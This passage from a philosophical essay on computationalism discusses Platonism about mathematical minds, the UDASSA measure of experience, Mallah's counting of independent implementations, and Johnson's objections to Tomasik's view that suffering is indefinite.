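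The proposed solution is Platonism about mathematics, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them or builds anything like them. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so the blogger attributes consciousness to the algorithm itself, or to an abstract run of it on a particular input. On this view, who is conscious doesn't depend on how physical systems are mapped onto computations. The brain uses a mind as bees use the hexagonal tiling of the plane, which they didn't invent.

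Bishop argued that computationalism implies that every rock contains countless minds, which he calls pixies. The blogger accepts that the pixies exist but denies that they are in the rock, so smashing it does not affect them. This view is easier for the blogger to accept than for most people because the blogger already believes the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, on which our universe is one mathematical structure among all the possible ones.

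A reader named Mike objected that a pixie would then be related to its rock exactly as we are to our bodies, since every mind exists abstractly anyway. The blogger replied that a human mind receives input from the world and acts on it, while we can neither affect a pixie nor be affected by one. To communicate with a pixie, we would have to build something like a supercomputer, and computationalists already expect supercomputers to be able to host minds. This is a good reason not to worry about rocks, but Mike also pointed out that Platonism makes vagueness worse. If every algorithm exists, so does every slight variation on yours, and there is no obvious point where the variations stop being you or stop being conscious.

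The position has an even more serious problem in ethics. If every possible experience exists timelessly, torturing someone adds no suffering and preventing torture removes none. The blogger says that switching off a simulated world isn't genocide, because the simulation only showed us a world that exists anyway. On this view, shooting someone is still wrong because it separates the victim from people who love them and causes grief. But that doesn't explain why it is wrong to torture someone nobody would miss. The view also seems to imply that simulating a person in agony is harmless. To avoid these conclusions, we must hold that some experiences count for more than others and that our actions can change how much they count.

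### Why is experience orderly?

Anyone who accepts that all computations exist also needs such a measure to explain why ordinary experience is orderly. Suppose your next moment of experience takes 1,000 bits to describe. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length, and almost all of them are noise. If all computations count equally, you should expect the room around you to turn into static, but it never does. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* includes Nevin Climenhaga's related objection that the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis predicts that most observers would be Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form when particles happen to come together in the right way and that fall apart almost at once.

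*Summary of UDASSA* proposes a measure that could help. The measure of an experience is the probability that a universal Turing machine would output it when given a random program. This is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is now the Kolmogorov complexity of the experience rather than of a mapping. Under the proposal, you should also reason as if your present moment of experience had been drawn at random from all such moments, with higher-measure moments more likely to be drawn.

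On this account, most of our measure probably comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe with simple laws, and the other finds the observer in it. Together they can be much shorter than a program that describes the observer directly.

We can work out why this favors order. Suppose the two parts take *n* bits, and the laws of physics determine what comes next. To produce a chaotic moment instead, a program has to follow the laws up to now, break off, and print 1,000 arbitrary bits. If it takes *s* bits to say when and how to break off, each program of this kind has n + s + 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so their total weight is

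2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2^−(n + s + 1,000) = 2^−(n + s).

The chaotic continuation has 2⁻ˢ times the weight of the orderly one, so if *s* is 50, you should expect chaos about once in 10¹⁵ such moments.

That result is impressive for so few assumptions, but the mapping problem remains. The part of the program that finds an observer in a universe is itself a mapping from physical states to a mind. The proposal handles contrived mappings as Tomasik does, by giving less weight to longer ones, so it also depends on the choice of programming language.

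The measure also applies to tables and the number 3. If you are more likely to be something with high measure, you might apparently have been a table. *Summary of UDASSA* acknowledges this and suggests that we compare ourselves only with things of similar nature and complexity. This is reasonable, but we then need another way to decide which things are similar enough to us to be conscious.

On this proposal, our actions matter again, because each additional copy of an experience increases its measure. Running a simulation of torture would therefore make that suffering count for more, even if it would have existed anyway.

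### How many times does one mind count?

If the number of copies matters, we need a way to count them. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, rejects some mappings but shows that counting is difficult even among legitimate ones. Imagine a computer whose switches can each take any whole value from −n to n. Every switch is currently at −s or +s, and the computer treats the sign as a binary digit. A mapping can cover all magnitudes or only some, such as 1, 3 and 6, as long as it includes s. Each of the other n − 1 magnitudes can be included or left out, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ mappings, which is 512 for n = 10 and 524,288 for n = 20.

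If each mapping counted separately, a person whose neurons were large switches could demand as many votes as a city. Mallah therefore counts only *independent* implementations. On one version of his rule, two implementations are independent if each could have started in any of its states, whatever state the other was in. The 512 mappings all use the same switches, so we can't set their starting states separately, and together they count only once. The measure of a conscious computation is the largest number of independent implementations of it that we can find.

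This rule suggests answers to some questions about Searle's room. Searle and his partner could have started from different states, so they presumably count as two. Johnson quotes a similar puzzle from Scott Aaronson, in which a computer simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. If the computer takes the vote only at the end, the three runs are independent, and any pain in the simulation would count three times. If it takes a vote after every step and overwrites whichever run disagrees, the runs can't continue from different states, and the pain may count only once.

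Mallah mainly wants to test computationalism against physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of an experiment occurs in some branch of reality. According to the *Born rule*, which experiments support, the probability of an outcome is the square of a number called its amplitude. Suppose the rule gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If each outcome's branch contains one implementation of you, counting implementations gives each outcome a probability of one half, but physicists who repeat the experiment see the first outcome about 90% of the time.

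So a simple way of counting minds conflicts with observation, at least if the many-worlds interpretation is true. Mallah suggests dividing the branches into pieces of equal size, as measured by squared amplitude, and counting one implementation for each piece. With pieces of 0.001, there are 900 implementations in one branch and 100 in the other, which matches the Born rule. He grants some merit to the objection that he chose this method to get the right answer. The method shows only that computationalism could fit the evidence. Still, few other proposals in the debate about mappings have been open to any experimental test.

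### Can we care about something so undefined?

A measure or a set of weights specifies how much each reading counts, but it can't settle anything until people agree on it. Johnson's criticism of the Foundational Research Institute includes three ethical objections that don't depend on his popcorn example.

Johnson argues that Tomasik is inconsistent in treating suffering as too indefinite to define objectively but definite enough to build an ethical movement around. Suppose somebody tells you that "gnireffus" is the worst thing in the cosmos and that we must minimize it, but also that it has no privileged definition and nobody can objectively tell whether a physical system contains any. You would probably not donate to reduce it. Johnson claims that we can care about something only to the degree that we can define it objectively.

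Tomasik denies that the looseness of "consciousness" as a category makes reducing suffering less important, and Max Daniel makes a similar point by comparison with tables. Johnson's invented word, which is "suffering" spelled backward, differs from the real word because we know many examples of suffering, such as burns and toothaches, and knew them before anyone tried to define it. People also work to reduce poverty and corruption without agreeing on exact definitions. So Johnson's claim about caring and defining is too strong, although his worry is reasonable for simulated brains and other systems unlike any of our examples.

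Johnson also thinks Tomasik's view leads to "intuition duels". Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another computationalist, is confident that they aren't conscious because they lack higher-order reasoning. If there is no fact about what suffering is, Johnson says, the two men have no way to agree, and the problem will be worse for artificial minds and aliens.

Part of such a dispute is factual, since scientists can investigate what kinds of reasoning a pig is capable of. With a classifier, the two sides would also have to state which features they count and how heavily they weigh each one, so they could find out exactly where they differ. But if they agree about everything in the pig's brain and still disagree about whether it matters, Tomasik has to treat this as a difference in values, and Johnson is right that nothing in physics could settle it. Realists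 believe the question has a correct answer, but they may have no way of finding it, so their view doesn't end the dispute either.

When Johnson asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik answered that a better definition should fit our feelings of empathy, our principles of non-discrimination and our understanding of cognitive science. He compared this with choosing a definition of justice. Johnson objects that views about suffering can converge on the truth only if there is a truth that makes them converge.

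This is correct about converging *on the truth*, but people can come to agree for other reasons. They have similar brains and feelings, they learn the same science, and they dislike being inconsistent. Tomasik can hope for this kind of agreement without assuming an independent fact. But he can call the result accurate only by the standards that produced it, and he can't expect aliens with different feelings to reach it.

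### Unclear cases and no cases

All three objections are much stronger if there are no clear cases of suffering than if only some cases are unclear. A man with no hair is certainly bald, even though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Similarly, it may be definite that someone with a toothache is in pain even if it is indefinite whether an insect is.

If every mapping counted equally, we couldn't settle even the clear cases. During a toothache, your brain could be read equally well as a person in pain or as a contented one, and so could the popcorn. We would then have no reason to treat the toothache. Giving natural readings far more weight than contrived ones restores the difference. But this doesn't help with a system like Shagrir's gates if it has two equally natural readings, one in pain and one not. Such a system differs from an ordinary unclear case because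 both readings are definite.

Tomasik chooses his weights partly by judgment, so it matters whether a conclusion would survive a different choice. In the robot example, let the reading with no feeling keep its weight of 0.09, and let the delighted reading have weight *w*. The total is then

−10 × (0.91 − w) + 100 × w = −9.1 + 110w,

which is negative as long as *w* is less than about 0.083. Two people who think the weight is 1% and 5% can still agree that the robot is badly off.

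They can't so easily settle how much weight the contrived reading should get. If its weight is 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, it contributes −1 instead of −1,000, and if the weight is 10⁻⁴, it contributes −100,000. Nothing about the robot or our ordinary judgments of suffering determines which weight to use, so Johnson's complaint about disputes that nobody can resolve is justified here.
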